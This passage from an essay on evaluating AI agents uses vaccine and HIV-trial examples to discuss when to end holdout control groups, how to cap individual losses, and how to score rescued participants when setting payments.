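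*Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how Moderna changed its protocol to tell participants which group they were in and offer the vaccine to those on placebo, instead of using a blinded crossover. Pfizer made a similar offer. People who knew they had been vaccinated months earlier could relax their precautions before the others did, which would make protection appear to fade faster. Novavax, whose vaccine came later, did carry out a blinded crossover.

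The months of placebo follow-up before the offers were still useful. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. After the offers, Moderna could still compare people vaccinated at different times. During the Delta wave of summer 2021, those who had started on placebo had 36% fewer cases than those vaccinated about five months earlier. This suggests that protection was fading, but Delta had not been circulating during the placebo comparison, so the trial couldn't show what share of Delta cases the vaccine prevented. Researchers had to estimate that from people who had chosen whether to get vaccinated.

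The same method could extend an AI holdout's usefulness after its members get the agent:

*benefit now = first benefit + (long-time users' outcome − new users' outcome)*

If the first trial found a gain of five points, and long-time users are now two points ahead of people who have just started, the estimated benefit for long-time users is seven points. But this assumes the agent still gives new users a five-point gain. That assumption is riskier for an AI agent than for a vaccine, because the company may have replaced the model since the first trial. People will also know whether they have the agent, so the crossover can't be blinded.

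### A stopping test for an AI holdout

Before each new period, a payer can compare what the holdout will lose with what another period's baseline is worth. The holdout should continue only if

*people held out × expected benefit per person < value of the next baseline*

Putting a value on the baseline is the hard part. Suppose an agent serves 10,000 principals, and a holdout of 500 goes without it. Each quarter there is a 10% chance that an update has made the agent harmful, lowering every principal's welfare by two points per quarter. With the holdout, the payer would detect this 80% of the time and could then withdraw the update two quarters sooner than otherwise. This protection is worth 3,200 points (10% × 80% × 10,000 × 2 × 2). The payer also values an accurate bill at 200 points, which is the welfare it could buy elsewhere with the money it would otherwise waste.

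Now suppose the agent gets better each quarter, and its good record makes a harmful update seem less likely:

| Quarter | Expected benefit per person | Withheld welfare | Chance of a harmful update | Value of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 250 | 10% | 3,400 |
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 5% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 2% | 840 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,500 | 1% | 520 |

The payer should end this holdout after the second quarter. As the agent improves, members of the holdout lose more by going without it, and the results become less likely to change the payer's decisions.

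A smaller holdout might be justified for a little longer. Halving it for the third quarter would reduce the loss to 500 points, but the chance of detecting the harm would fall to about 52%, so the protection would be worth about 415. The smaller holdout would pass the test only if the payer valued the less precise bill at 85 points or more. In the fourth quarter it would lose 750 points and fail even if the bill were still valued at the full 200. If the company replaced the agent's model and the chance of harm went back up to 10%, the test would justify a new holdout for a quarter or two.

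These inputs are guesses, and the company that runs the agent should not supply them. If the company's pay after the holdout ends depends on the last measured benefit, it gains from ending the holdout right after a lucky quarter. The payer would then overestimate the benefit, as people do when they take the result of an early-stopped trial at face value. Basing later payments on several quarters, including the weak ones, would greatly reduce the error.

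When being left out may do real harm, though, the payer should be willing to stop on weaker evidence than a drug trial would require, without waiting for an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. A medical trial that stops on a false alarm may change treatment for everyone, and doctors may refuse to repeat it. A payer who ends a holdout too soon loses some information but can draw a new holdout group next quarter.

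### Losses that others' gains cannot justify

The stopping test has a serious flaw. If an agent served enough people, the test would let people in the holdout die for the sake of a slightly safer product. If the agent in the example served a million people instead of 10,000, the third quarter's protection would be worth at least 64,000 points. The test would then let each of the 500 people in the holdout lose up to 128 points in a quarter, more than the whole welfare scale from 0 to 100.

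Many people think no number of small benefits can justify this. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon argued we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Angell's position is similar in that she thought participants' well-being must always come before the goals of research, especially when the research is important enough to tempt people to forget this.

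However, the people who gain may also face serious harm. The Bangkok trial could help prevent infection in 1,900 babies a year, each with as much at stake as a baby in the placebo group. Scanlon's argument doesn't justify ignoring their interests. But the women in the placebo group were relying on researchers who knew of an effective treatment and gave them a placebo. Future patients had no such relationship with the researchers, and a different trial design might have helped them too.

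A complete ban on risk would also go too far. It would rule out every holdout, because going without almost any useful service slightly raises someone's chance of a bad outcome. A workable rule is to limit what any one person may lose before adding up losses and benefits across people. Once there is good evidence that the agent prevents death, lasting injury or a similar disaster, and the payer could provide it, the holdout should end, however valuable the baseline is. The stopping test applies only to losses below that limit, such as a few dollars on an electricity bill.

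The limit on withholding should depend on evidence about the particular people in the holdout. Suppose an agent that reminds people to take their medicines prevents one stroke a year per 1,000 users, and nearly all the prevented strokes would have been in people with an irregular heartbeat. A payer could give the agent to everyone with that condition and keep a holdout among the others. The baseline would no longer cover the people the agent helps most, but they shouldn't have to wait for treatment to make the invoice more accurate.

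### Rescuing people in the holdout

Even a holdout with small average losses can include someone who gets into danger. A rescue exception lets that person get help immediately from the agent or a human. As with the most urgent alerts in the Kenyan clinics, the payer should define the danger signs in advance and apply them to both groups. Someone with no stake in the payment should decide when a person shows those signs.

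Rescues distort the baseline, and leaving rescued people out of the calculation makes the problem worse. Suppose 95 of 100 people in a holdout have a welfare of 60, and the other five would fall to 10 without help. A rescue brings each of the five back up to 50. Principals average 65, none of them needs rescuing, and the agent earns $10 per point:

| How the contract counts the five | Baseline | Measured gain | Payment per principal |
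|---|---|---|---|
| At 10, as if nobody had helped | 57.5 | 7.5 | $75 |
| At 50, their welfare after rescue | 59.5 | 5.5 | $55 |
| Not at all | 60 | 5 | $50 |
| At a fixed score of 20 | 58 | 7 | $70 |

The first row is the correct payment, but nobody knows how far the five would have fallen without the rescue. Scoring them after the rescue treats the payer's help as part of life without the agent. Dropping them is worse, because it leaves only the people who were doing well. A fixed score comes closest to the correct payment, if it is agreed beforehand and given to anyone in either group who needs rescuing. It shouldn't be set too low, because each rescue in the holdout would then raise the company's pay by more than the agent's benefit justifies.

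Lallemant and colleagues avoided this bias in another way. When they stopped the shortest zidovudine course, some women assigned to it had not yet given birth, and the researchers switched them so that their babies would get the long course. They then left out of the efficacy analysis all 87 women who had joined that group on or after a set date, including those who had already given birth. If they had left out only the women they switched, whether a woman was counted would have depended on when she gave birth. A payer that rescues a whole holdout at once can do the same by ending the measurement for everyone on the same date.

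A rescue exception also works only if the danger can be detected in time. In trial 076, a positive test in a newborn came too late for zidovudine to prevent the infection, so no rescue exception could have protected the placebo group. An agent that catches a dangerous drug interaction before the first dose raises the same problem. People in its holdout group need the warning from the start, so a promise to step in later can't make the holdout safe.
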